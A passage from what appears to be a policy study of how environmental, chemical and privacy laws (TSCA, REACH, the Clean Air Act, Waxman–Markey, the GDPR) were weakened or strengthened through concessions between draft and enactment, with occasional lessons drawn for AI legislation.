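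- Unions, which began a concerted campaign in 1975, wanted priority testing of workplace hazards and protection for workers who reported them.

The industry was also divided. Dow Chemical opposed any law, while Rohm and Haas supported a fairly strict Senate bill. At the time, Rohm and Haas was in litigation over 20 to 25 employee deaths, allegedly from lung cancer caused by one of its chemicals.

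The two sides also disagreed about the cost. Dow put it at $2 billion a year, the trade association at $358 million to $1.3 billion, and the EPA at $79 million to $142 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought $100 million to $200 million the least doubtful range and noted that nobody had counted the benefits. Its estimate was close to the EPA's, but worries about cost still helped persuade the Senate sponsors to postpone their bill and later replace it with one based on a House compromise.

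That compromise came from Representative Bob Eckhardt, a Texas Democrat. Companies would notify the EPA of every new chemical, as the Senate wanted, but not of new mixtures of existing chemicals, which had been a major worry for manufacturers. In May 1976 Eckhardt agreed to further changes that won industry support. The most important would have required the EPA to get a court order to keep a new chemical off the market. The final act lets the EPA issue the order itself, but a manufacturer can block it by objecting, and the EPA must then go to court.

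A late amendment that let either chamber of Congress cancel EPA rules might have killed the bill. President Ford considered that power unconstitutional and had just cited it in vetoing a pesticide bill. The Louisiana Republican who proposed the amendment then voted against the bill. Negotiators removed the amendment, both chambers passed the resulting bill by large majorities on 28 September, and Ford signed it on 11 October.

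### Scandals, unions and an approaching election

Several contamination scandals preceded the vote. In July 1975 news broke that a Virginia factory had poisoned dozens of its workers with Kepone, a pesticide that damages the nervous system. Members of Congress also cited vinyl chloride, mercury, arsenic and asbestos, and attended a special screening of a CBS documentary, *The American Way of Cancer*. The scandals' clearest effect on the text was the controls on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), the only chemicals the original act regulates by name. Manufacturers used these long-lasting pollutants in electrical equipment. The Senate added specific controls on PCBs on the floor in March 1976. A House committee rejected similar controls by 19 votes to 16 in June, but the full House added them in August.

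The scandals don't explain why the chambers finally agreed, since both had already passed bills in 1972 and 1973, but the coming election may help explain it. In mid-1976 *In Anticipation* (1976), an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, suggested that if Jimmy Carter looked likely to win, the industry might prefer a law that year to a stronger one the next. The law-journal history lists the same calculation among the reasons the act passed, along with Ford's reluctance to veto a union-backed bill less than a month before the election. This fits the spatial model's account of fallbacks, because manufacturers no longer expected the status quo to continue if they blocked the bill. But the union campaign, the scandals and the election all came within about 18 months, and the sponsors were tired of stalemate, so this one case can't show which factor mattered most.

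### How the wording made a ban hard to defend

The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed about 60,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without new testing. The EPA could order tests, but usually only by finding, in a formal rule, that a chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk", which was hard to show without test results. According to Creager, the EPA had required testing of only about 200 existing chemicals by 2009.

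This exemption reduced opposition from companies with products already on sale, but it covered most of the market for decades because chemicals stay in use for a long time. Developers replace AI models much faster, so a similar exemption in an AI law would matter less after a few years unless it also covered updated versions of the exempt models.

To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk, consider its benefits and the rule's economic effects, and choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. Courts would check whether "substantial evidence" supported the rule, a stricter test than they normally apply. Environmental groups had objected to this test at hearings. Senator Warren Magnuson, one of the act's sponsors, assured colleagues that the test wouldn't unduly hinder the EPA. *In Anticipation* warned that judges often struggle to review decisions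 about future harm.

The EPA chose asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, as its test case. It began work in 1979 and in 1989 issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

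The judges objected mainly that the EPA had compared a total ban only with no further action. Because the act required the least burdensome remedy, they held that the EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits at each step. A ban, as the most burdensome option, needed the strongest justification. The judges also criticised the EPA for counting benefits over only 13 years, ignoring the dangers of substitutes, and using exposure estimates that the public had no chance to challenge.

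They also objected to the cost of particular bans. Based on the discounted figure, the whole rule would have cost about $3–5 million per life saved. But the ban on asbestos pipe would have cost $128–227 million to save about three lives, or $43–76 million each. The EPA argued that lives saved after 2000 justified the cost, but it hadn't estimated how many there would be.

The EPA didn't reissue the asbestos ban, and many people concluded that the act's cost-benefit requirement had made it unworkable. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, uses internal EPA records to dispute this. The White House budget office, lobbied by the asbestos industry, caused much of the delay. EPA officials also left risks to the general population out of their analysis, assumed that protective equipment would keep workers safer than many agency experts believed, and refused to put a monetary value on lives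 saved. Rothschild argues that a fuller analysis would have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs.

Rothschild's evidence weakens the case for blaming the cost-benefit test, but the act's wording still mattered. Although a better analysis might have saved the ban, the EPA had to analyse every milder option only because the act required the least burdensome one. Conceding a phrase like this is risky for a sponsor because it leaves the bill's stated powers intact, and how much it weakens them may become clear only when a court interprets it 15 years later.

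### Why the chemical industry came to want a federal law

The EPA's inactivity eventually created a problem for manufacturers. The 1976 act overrode state rules mostly for chemicals that the EPA had regulated, and the agency had regulated very few. States passed their own laws, and by the 2010s, according to Rothschild, they had more than 1,100 on chemical hazards. Companies can't easily make a different product for each state, so they often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products.

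The industry began to ask Congress for uniform national rules because it now faced a growing number of state laws in addition to the weak federal one. Companies have since sought the same kind of preemption of state laws in privacy and AI bills.

Early reform bills, led by Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, were much more ambitious than the eventual law. His 2010 bill would have made companies prove that their chemicals were safe. After his death, a different coalition advanced a version led by Democrat Tom Udall of New Mexico and Republican David Vitter of Louisiana. Udall worked closely with the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby. According to Claims Journal's *Chemical Regulation Overhaul Bill Faces Opposition in Senate* (2015), Senator Barbara Boxer pointed out that computer coding in a draft identified the council, and Udall's staff replied that the council was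 one of many groups that had suggested changes.

Boxer represented California, which had one of the strongest state programmes. She had stopped the bill in 2014 as chair of the Senate environment committee, but lost that position when Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015. The Environmental Defense Fund supported reform on terms that other environmental groups, including the Environmental Working Group and Earthjustice, opposed. Attorneys general from eight states also opposed those terms.

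The biggest dispute was over preemption, which K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) blames for the failure of earlier attempts. An early draft would have stopped states from acting on a high-priority chemical as soon as the EPA began studying it, even if the study took years. Three Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse, Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley, opposed the bill for this reason, then negotiated to make that gap in protection much shorter. The bill had 60 cosponsors by the time the Senate passed it by voice vote in December 2015, according to the Congressional Record's *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2015). The House approved the final text by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016. Boxer also voted for it, calling it better than the existing law.

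Democrats accepted wider preemption of state law in exchange for a rule that the EPA must ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The EPA still considers costs when choosing a remedy, but it no longer has to pick the least burdensome one. The agency must also assess new chemicals before they reach the market. If it finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict that use. The final act preserved state restrictions imposed before 22 April 2016 and allowed states to apply for waivers.

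Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain because Democrats gave up state powers in exchange for removing a cost-benefit test that hadn't been the main problem. The deal also left the EPA free to define risks narrowly, so what states gained, unlike what they gave up, depended on how future administrations ran the agency. Under the first Trump administration, the EPA excluded exposures that other laws covered and again assumed that workers wore protective equipment. If it then found no unreasonable risk, that finding could also block state action.

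The 2016 act supports the prediction that concessions work when they satisfy someone whose consent a bill needs. Preemption won the support of an industry with influence over the Republican majority, and the changes for states won over Democrats who could have held the bill up. But Boxer's loss of the committee chair may have mattered as much as either concession, because she had blocked the bill a year earlier.

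### How REACH reversed the exemption for existing chemicals

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test a new chemical before selling more than 10 kilograms of it a year. Chemicals sold before September 1981 faced much lighter demands, although they made up most of the market. This gave companies a reason to keep using old, poorly understood chemicals instead of developing new ones.

The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) proposed a single system for new and existing chemicals. It was a white paper, which set out the Commission's plans before it drafted a law. Companies would have to register and supply safety data on any chemical if they made or imported more than one tonne of it a year. This covered about 30,000 existing chemicals. The main burden of showing that a chemical was safe to use would move from governments to companies. The most dangerous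 chemicals would need official authorisation for each use.

Industry lobbied hard against the cost of REACH. A study done for German industry had predicted that the Commission's earlier plans would, in the worst case, eliminate more than two million jobs in Germany. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the industry's impact studies flawed in *Bulldozing REACH* (2005). The Commission estimated the direct cost of its 2003 proposal at €2.3 billion over 11 years. That is about €210 million a year, or less than 0.04% of the EU's chemical sales in 2004, but it excludes costs to companies that buy chemicals.

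Even when the average cost is that small, some products can face serious problems. Suppose a set of tests costs €50,000. That is €5 a tonne for a chemical that sells 10,000 tonnes, but €25,000 a tonne for one that sells two, and the company may stop making it. REACH reduces this problem by requiring more data as tonnage rises, with thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

The Commission narrowed the plan before sending it to Parliament and the Council. Leblond (2003), in *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*, attributes the cuts to fierce industry lobbying and a joint warning of deindustrialisation from the leaders of France, Germany and the UK. The proposal exempted many polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics) and reduced the data required for chemicals below ten tonnes. Critics quoted by edie, an environmental news site, complained that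 proper safety data would be required only above a threshold a thousand times higher than the existing one for new chemicals. REACH therefore loosened the rules for new chemicals sold in small amounts, even though it tightened them for old ones.

US officials also lobbied against the plan. Investigators for the US Congress obtained emails and cables showing that the Bush administration had been meeting American chemical companies since 2001 to hear their concerns about REACH.

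Parliament and the Council adopted the law in December 2006. It kept registration, authorisation and the shift in the burden of proof, but many existing chemicals in the 1–10 tonne band needed only basic physical data and any safety information the company already had. That band contained most of the 30,000 chemicals but only a small share of the total tonnage, so the law looks much narrower when measured by number of chemicals than by volume.

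Tonnage is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a small quantity of a very toxic chemical can do more harm than a large quantity of a mild one. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten companies could each make 0.9 tonnes of the same chemical, nine tonnes in total, without any of them having to register it.

### First and final versions compared

| Feature | US draft and bill, 1970–71 | US act, 1976 | EU white paper, 2001 | EU law, 2006 |
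|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Chemical makers, except for pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics | Much the same; mixtures exempt from notice before sale, small firms from most reporting | Makers and importers of over 1 tonne a year | Much the same; polymers exempt from registration |
| What they must do | Test new chemicals before sale (1970 draft only); report data | Give 90 days' notice of new chemicals; test if the EPA issues a rule | Register chemicals and supply test data, with more at higher tonnages | The same, with much less data for many existing chemicals below 10 tonnes |
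| How it is enforced | EPA may restrict chemicals it finds hazardous; civil and criminal penalties | EPA must show unreasonable risk and use the least burdensome remedy; citizens may sue | No sale without registration; authorisation for the most dangerous chemicals | The same; applicants for authorisation must also assess substitutes |
| When it applies | Before sale for new chemicals (1970 draft only); otherwise when the EPA acts | From January 1977; PCBs phased out over two and a half years | Existing chemicals registered in stages by 2012 | In stages by 2018 |
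| Which other laws it displaces | State rules on chemicals the EPA regulates, except bans on a use | Much the same, but states may seek waivers | Separate EU rules for new and existing chemicals | The same |

REACH kept more of its original design than the US act did. This may be partly because the Commission decides what to propose and no president can veto the result, whereas the US Commerce Department could remove premarket testing before Congress saw the bill. Another possible reason is that the Commission was replacing an exemption that its own review had found to be failing, while the US was regulating most of these chemicals for the first time. Comparing only two laws, passed 30 years apart, isn't enough to tell how much each difference mattered.

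The cuts to REACH also have two possible explanations, industry lobbying and the regulators' workload. Lobbying preceded the cuts, and the threshold that rose most was the one industry complained about. But regulators had to process tens of thousands of registrations, so starting with high-volume chemicals would have made sense even without lobbying.

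## Air pollution and climate law: two successes and a failure in the US

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 became stricter between its first draft and final text, whereas the Toxic Substances Control Act and REACH became weaker. President Nixon asked for a stronger air pollution law in 1970, and the one Congress passed that year went further than he wanted. In 1990 Congress ended a decade of deadlock over acid rain by creating a market in pollution permits. The Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009 was modeled on that approach but failed in the Senate.

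### How the Clean Air Act became stricter

Earlier federal laws on air pollution imposed few requirements. A 1955 act paid for research, and the Air Quality Act of 1967 left regulation to the states, with standards that varied by region. The environment was barely an issue in the 1968 presidential election, according to Daniels, Follett and Davis in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, followed in 1969, and the first Earth Day, in April 1970, drew nearly one in ten Americans. In a White House poll of May 1971, 79% of respondents called air and water pollution a very important problem, and 45% would have shut down polluting plants even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. The poll came five months after the 1970 Clean Air Act, so it can't prove that public opinion caused the vote, but politicians were clearly responding to real public concern.

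Nixon also had a rival in Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution and was likely to run for president in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, recalled that Nixon didn't share the public's concern about the environment but cared a great deal about staying in office (Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016)). Nixon told an aide not to try to "out-clean" Muskie and aimed for a position between Muskie's committee and a more conservative one in the House. Even so, the administration proposed national air quality standards, a big step beyond the 1967 law, and Muskie then went further.

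Some scholars call this "policy escalation". Nixon and Muskie each tried to outdo the other to win credit, and the result was stricter than either would have chosen alone. The simple spatial model can't produce that result, because it assumes that politicians care only about the policy itself. If Nixon preferred 3 on a ten-point scale of strictness and Muskie preferred 6, both would have preferred a bill at 6 to one at 8. But they might both accept 8 if voters would punish whoever looked weaker. Daniels and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Christopher Ahlers, who argues instead that the act continued a gradual growth of federal power that began in 1955.

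The act's best-known provision was a fixed target for cars. At a hearing, Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri pressed the head of the federal air pollution agency for a deadline, but the official asked for "a reasonable time." The committee decided that from 1975, new cars would have to emit 90% less pollution than the 1970 standards allowed. A newspaper article that Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (1970) quotes the committee's senior Republican, John Sherman Cooper, admitting that nobody knew whether carmakers could do it. Cooper argued that they wouldn't make their best effort without a fixed standard.

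The bill also let carmakers request a one-year extension if they showed that the target was impossible, and share pollution technology without breaking antitrust law. Cooper and Muskie both noted that Congress could change the deadline later. These options made it less risky to vote for a target that might prove unachievable. Legislators could also state the target as a number because they could measure exhaust. A similar target for frontier AI would be harder to write, since there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

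The existing law was about to expire, which also helped, because Congress had to pass some kind of clean air bill that year. The Senate passed Muskie's version by 73 votes to 0 on 22 September 1970. Robert Griffin of Michigan, a firm supporter of the car industry, made only a nominal protest before voting for it (Time, 1970). The House had passed its own bill by 374 to 1. Nixon considered vetoing the final version because of the car rules, but aides advised him to sign it and seek amendments later (Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty*, 2020). He signed it on 31 December.

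Carmakers kept fighting the act, and by June 1973 Muskie was complaining to the Senate about their national campaign to change it (Congressional Record's *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973)). The EPA and Congress postponed the deadline, but manufacturers still began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year. A specific target can achieve more than a vague duty that companies meet on time, even if the target's deadline is postponed.

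The act was much more lenient toward old power plants, because its federal emission limits for power plants applied only to new ones. Like the exemption for existing chemicals, this made the law easier to pass but left out most of the problem. It also gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. By 1985, plants that didn't meet the 1971 standard for new ones produced 83% of the sulphur dioxide from US power generation, according to *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998).

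### How the deadlock over acid rain ended

Sulphur dioxide from coal plants, many of them in the Midwest, was falling as acid rain on the Northeast and Canada. Members of Congress introduced many bills in the 1980s to reduce these emissions, but the costs would have fallen heavily on a few Midwestern states. Proposals to share the cost through a national electricity tax angered the West and Northeast.

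Joskow and Schmalensee identify three people who blocked these bills. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, feared that any clean air bill would also tighten car standards. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats, represented West Virginia, a major producer of high-sulphur coal. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

Two of the three obstacles were gone by 1989. George H. W. Bush had won the presidency after promising to be an environmental president, and George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd as majority leader. The opposition was also shrinking. The number of miners in eastern coal mines fell by 43% between 1980 and 1990, while membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, grew more than sixfold. The Environmental Defense Fund had circulated a plan for tradable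 permits in 1988, so the new administration had a proposal ready, which Kingdon's theory implies is an advantage.

Bush announced the plan in June 1989. A Senate committee approved a stricter bill by 15 votes to 1 that November, but Bush threatened to veto it unless its cost came down. Mitchell then held weeks of closed-door talks between senators and the White House. The resulting compromise delayed the first round of new car standards and made the second round conditional (League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel* (1990)). It also made the smog rules weaker, in some respects weaker than existing law (League of Conservation Voters' *Controlling Smog* (1990)). The environmental side lost the related floor votes by 52 to 46 and 53 to 46.

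The Senate passed the compromise by 89 to 11 in April 1990, and the House passed its version by 401 to 21 in May (EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*). Negotiators met from July to October. The House approved the final text by 401 to 25 on 26 October, and the Senate approved it by 89 to 10 the next day (dates from U.S. House of Representatives, 1990, and U.S. Senate records; votes from the Natural Resources Council of Maine's *Climate Action Needs Bipartisan Spirit*). Bush signed the bill on 15 November.

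### Did free permits win over the losers?

The acid rain programme capped total emissions and issued "allowances", each of which let its holder emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons, and the law allows 100 tons in total. Plant A can cut its emissions for $200 a ton and plant B for $600. If each gets 50 allowances, A can cut all its emissions and sell its 50 allowances to B for $400 each. A breaks even, and B pays $20,000. If legislators want B's support, they can give it all 100 allowances instead. A then pays $20,000 to cut its emissions, B pays nothing, and total emissions are still 100 tons.

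Officials expected the real allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, so Congress had plenty to offer the states that had fought the bill. To test whether those states were favored, Joskow and Schmalensee compared the allocation for 2000–2009 with several simpler rules. They found almost the opposite. The dirtier plants got 4.7 million allowances a year, compared with 5.4 million under one simple rule, while the cleanest plants got 0.86 million instead of 0.39 million. West Virginia received 18% less than the average of the simpler rules, and California received about three times as much. Once the coal states could no longer block a law, the more numerous clean states used their majority to take a larger share.

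Coal interests did better in the programme's first phase, from 1995 to 1999. The Senate gave bonus allowances to utilities that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, because those utilities could then keep buying high-sulphur coal. It started the programme a year earlier than Bush had proposed and used the extra emissions reductions to offset the bonuses. Joskow and Schmalensee suggest that some coal states may have accepted fewer allowances later in return for more at the start, or cared more about miners' jobs than about allowances. Schmalensee had worked on the Bush administration's proposal and its talks with the Senate, so their account is well informed but not independent.

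Byrd also tried to compensate miners directly, but his amendment offering generous aid to those who lost their jobs failed by one vote. Senator Joe Biden switched sides during the roll call after the White House chief of staff warned that the amendment would mean no clean air bill that year (Los Angeles Times (1990)). Two conservative Republicans from states without high-sulphur coal miners voted for the aid. Joskow and Schmalensee think the two hoped it would provoke a veto. A concession to one group can therefore kill a bill if the concession is unacceptable to someone else whose consent the bill needs. The final law had a smaller aid programme for displaced workers. Its budget was $250 million, of which the government had spent less than $29 million by May 1995.

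The concessions didn't win over the firmest opponents. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* lists five Democrats who voted against the Senate bill in April: both senators from West Virginia, both from Illinois and one from Ohio. Illinois ended up with more allowances than the simpler rules would have given it, although negotiators adjusted the shares after that vote. The scrubber bonuses may have helped persuade less determined senators, but there is no way to check because senators settled the allocation in private and never voted on it separately.

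### The climate bill passes the House

Skocpol (2013) explains in *Naming the Problem* that the 1990 law became the model for climate campaigners. In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to promote a similar market in greenhouse gas permits. They expected Democrats from coal and oil states to vote against any such bill, so they counted on business to win Republican votes. They published a detailed plan in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office.

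Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey released a draft bill on 31 March. It covered sources of about 85% of US greenhouse gas emissions and would have cut those emissions to 20% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It left open who would get the emission allowances, the question with the most money at stake (Holt (2009), in *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation*).

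Weeks of negotiation settled that question, along with disputes over offsets, which let companies pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making their own (Davis, Shea and Gelardi (2009), in *House Approves Historic Climate Legislation*). The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) describes the resulting bill, which would give free allowances to heavy manufacturers, some coal-fired power companies and oil refiners, and would give carmakers 3% of all allowances to help them build cleaner vehicles. The 2020 target for cutting emissions fell from 20% to 17%. The draft had required electricity suppliers to get 25% of their power from renewable sources by 2025, with up to a fifth of that from efficiency, and had set a separate target for saving energy. The House bill replaced both with a single target of 20% by 2020. It also dropped a standard for low-carbon fuel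 but kept the 2050 emissions target.

The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans supported it and 44 Democrats opposed it, mostly because of its effects on farming and on states that relied on coal (Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009)). The bill would have failed if four supporters had voted against it, so the concessions to coal and industry were probably necessary, even though nobody can identify which votes they won.

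### Why it died in the Senate

Conservative activists in the new Tea Party movement spent the summer protesting against the climate bill and Obama's health reform at public meetings held by members of Congress. Successive attempts at a Senate compromise failed. Republicans who had once supported limits on carbon, including John McCain, withdrew their support. The Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts. Majority leader Harry Reid gave up on the bill in July, when no version was close to 60 votes.

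The climate bill had never had 60 Democrats behind it, so losing the sixtieth seat hurt it less than it might seem. If ten of the 60 were always going to vote no, for example, the sponsors would have needed ten Republicans before Brown's victory and eleven after it. Health reform, by contrast, had already passed the Senate with 60 votes on Christmas Eve, and Democrats could make the remaining changes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate had voted in April 2009 not to use that procedure for a market in carbon permits.

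Many campaigners blamed the recession or Obama for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol rejects both explanations by comparing the bill with health reform, which passed in the same bad economy. The climate bill moved faster in 2009, and the White House helped find its last House votes. Health campaigners also complained that Obama didn't lead. When climate campaigners asked for more help, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans". The recession may still have hurt the climate bill more, because health reform offered something to people who feared losing their insurance along with their jobs, while a carbon price threatened to raise their energy bills.

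Skocpol puts more weight on how the two campaigns organised. Health reformers built a network that reached into states and towns, while climate reformers concentrated on bargains between companies and environmental groups in Washington. In Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, a climate organiser agreed and added that ordinary people couldn't follow the bill or see how it would help them. Her explanation is plausible, but it compares two campaigns that needed different votes. Health reform could pass with Democrats alone. A larger climate movement would have had to win over coal-state Democrats or Republicans, and it might have been weakest in their states.

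Skocpol also blames the Republican Party's move to the right, the explanation that Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* finds most convincing. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views of the climate threat doubled between 2001 and 2010, according to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013), and Republicans in Congress moved even further. Business groups could no longer deliver the votes that USCAP had counted on. Opponents' lobbying also helped defeat the bill, if Meng and Rode's estimate that it lowered the bill's chances by 13 points is roughly right.

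Legal Planet adds that failure is normal in a system with so many obstacles, so this bill's failure may not need a special explanation. The 60-vote rule explains why the sponsors needed Republicans, but not why senators who had supported similar bills a few years earlier abandoned this one. The change in the Republican Party explains that better.

The threat of regulation didn't persuade opponents to negotiate either. Courts had confirmed that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and both the House and Senate bills would have limited that power (Congressional Research Service, *Climate Change*, 2009). According to the spatial model, opponents should have preferred a negotiated bill to rules written by Obama's EPA. Perhaps they expected to block those rules as well. After winning the House in November 2010, Republicans tried to take this power away from the EPA.

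### Subsidies and the budget procedure

Democrats finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. They avoided the Senate's 60-vote requirement by using budget reconciliation, which allows certain tax and spending bills to pass by a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes from these bills any provision whose effect on the budget is only incidental, so a plain limit on emissions wouldn't qualify. The law relied mainly on tax credits and grants, worth about $370 billion by early estimates. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

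The bill needed every Democratic senator's vote, including that of Joe Manchin, who held Byrd's old seat in West Virginia. Manchin's opposition had already killed a plan to pay utilities that added clean power quickly and charge those that didn't. The final law also required the government to offer more land and sea for oil and gas drilling. Manchin voted for the bill after receiving these concessions.

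A law passed by a simple majority is also easier to undo. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut much of the 2022 law, again by 51 to 50 in the Senate. They ended tax credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. New wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for credits. Congress also delayed a fee on methane from oil and gas by ten years, but largely kept the credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture.

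Sponsors of AI bills could use reconciliation to fund safety research or a testing agency, but a requirement that developers test their models would probably fail the Byrd rule.

### What the concessions bought

| Feature | Clean Air Act, 1970: from the administration's position to the final law | Acid rain programme, 1990: from Bush's proposal to the final law | Waxman–Markey, 2009: from the March draft to the House bill |
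|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| What they must do | Stricter: new cars must pollute 90% less | Similar final cap; bonuses for scrubbers and clean states | Weaker 2020 target; weaker renewables rule; no fuel standard |
| How it is enforced | Stronger: citizens may sue | Much the same | Much the same |
| When it applies | Fixed dates replace "a reasonable time" | A year earlier, offset by bonus allowances | Much the same: most sources from 2012 |
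| Which other laws it displaces | National standards replace regional ones, as Nixon proposed | Repeals a 1977 rule on scrubbers, with little practical effect | Limits the EPA's existing powers over greenhouse gases, as in the draft |

As with the 2016 reform of US chemical law, the concessions that seem to have worked went to people who could stop the bill. In 1990, weaker car and smog rules won the support of a president who had threatened a veto. In 2009, free allowances and lower targets probably got the climate bill through the House. Those concessions also satisfied companies, but the companies couldn't win over Republican senators. An AI developer's endorsement may likewise do little for a sponsor unless it changes the mind of a legislator or governor whose consent the bill needs.

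## Privacy law: Europe's GDPR, California's privacy act and the failed US federal bills

In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy law by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. California had passed a privacy act in 2018 with no votes against it, a week after its sponsors rewrote the text. The act's opponents accepted it because they faced a ballot measure they liked even less. The EU spent more than four years on its own law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over the information that companies and public bodies hold about them.

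### Nearly 4,000 amendments to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive that member states had applied in very different ways. Companies that relied on people's consent to use their data would need explicit consent. The rules would cover foreign companies that served people in the EU. National data protection authorities would be able to fine companies up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover.

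American companies were lobbying by telephone before the European Commission published its GDPR proposal, according to the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2016). Businesses also dominated the Commission's public consultations. Yet Hildén's *The Politics of Datafication* (2019) compared the proposal with the position papers and found it closer to what civil society groups had wanted.

Members of the European Parliament then submitted 3,998 amendments (Moulonguet, 2016, *What drives the European Parliament?*). Activists built a website, LobbyPlag, that compared the amendments with leaked lobbying papers. For three British members, 23% to 25% of their amendments contained lobbyists' text (Open Rights Group, *Data Protection Regulation*). Amazon, eBay and credit companies had written some of that text (Hastings, 2013, *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*).

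Members copied text from digital rights groups as well as companies. Green and Pirate members took wording from Bits of Freedom and EDRi. LobbyPlag's activists also rated about 3,100 amendments from the lead committee, and judged that 40% would weaken privacy, 30% would strengthen it and 30% would do neither.

An amendment that one member submits is still far from becoming law, and Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, warned against reading too much into such amendments. Hildén later ran plagiarism software on the text that Parliament adopted. The closest match with any leaked paper was 16%, for a paper from EDRi. The American Chamber of Commerce's paper matched 12%, but most of this was wording the Commission had already used, and only one passage looked copied.

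An amendment copied from a lobby group may achieve little, as the case of "pseudonymous data" shows. Companies wanted lighter rules for this data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Critics replied that the rest of the record often reveals who the person is. Five members from two committees all proposed the American Chamber of Commerce's definition word for word. Parliament adopted a separate category for such data, but the final law doesn't have one.

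Searching for copied text can also miss successful lobbying. Industry groups argued for a "risk-based approach", under which companies have fewer duties when their use of data seems less dangerous. Parliament mostly left this out, but the member states' governments added it in the Council, and it stayed in the final law. In *Lobby In/Policy Out?* (2021), Hildén found that interest groups were the first to introduce several of the GDPR's key concepts. That is better evidence of influence than copied sentences, though governments may have had their own reasons for liking the same ideas.

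### Snowden and the lead negotiator

The European Parliament's rapporteur for the GDPR was Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green and committed privacy campaigner. Larger parties had objected to letting a small one lead on such an important law. The Greens got the role partly because they had saved up the points that parties use to claim each law. Albrecht told DW that he received nine times as many invitations from lobbyists as from other interest groups.

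In late May 2013 Albrecht complained that Parliament was only watering down existing law. A week later, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, which showed that American spies were collecting data from companies such as Google and Facebook. In October the lead committee approved Albrecht's report with one vote against. The full Parliament approved it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10 (European Commission's *Progress on EU data protection reform now irreversible following European Parliament vote* (2014)).

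Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that the revelations reversed Parliament's direction on the law. Coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers of the five largest EU countries, and companies once seen as experts came to be seen as accomplices. Laurer and Seidl (2020) map how the coalitions for and against the law changed and reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating the European Data-Driven Economy*. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, add that public attention particularly weakens foreign companies, because legislators don't want to appear to side with them.

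Moulonguet disagrees, at least about the content. Albrecht's report was already well advanced by June 2013, and interviewees could name only one part that changed because of Snowden, the rules on sending data to foreign authorities. Moulonguet credits the scandal with persuading hesitant parties to vote for the report, but credits Albrecht and the civil liberties committee with its strength. Albrecht's office drafted most of the compromises instead of leaving them to parliamentary staff. Several interviewees thought a committee concerned with industry would have produced a much weaker text.

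Both accounts have weaknesses. Rossi's evidence that Parliament was heading for a weak law consists largely of proposed amendments, opinions from less important committees and warnings from people who wanted to raise the alarm. Moulonguet relied on a small number of interviews, several with people who had worked on the report and might prefer to credit their own efforts. Most likely, Albrecht would have written a strong report even without Snowden's disclosures, but it would have passed by a smaller margin or lost some provisions in the vote.

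The scandal had much less effect on the Council. Its version, agreed in June 2015, was closer to what businesses wanted, and Hildén found that the Council usually got its way where it and Parliament proposed different changes. Olson's theory would predict this once public attention fades. But governments also wanted exceptions for their own police forces, researchers and welfare offices, so industry lobbying can't explain all the difference.

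### What the GDPR lost, kept and gained

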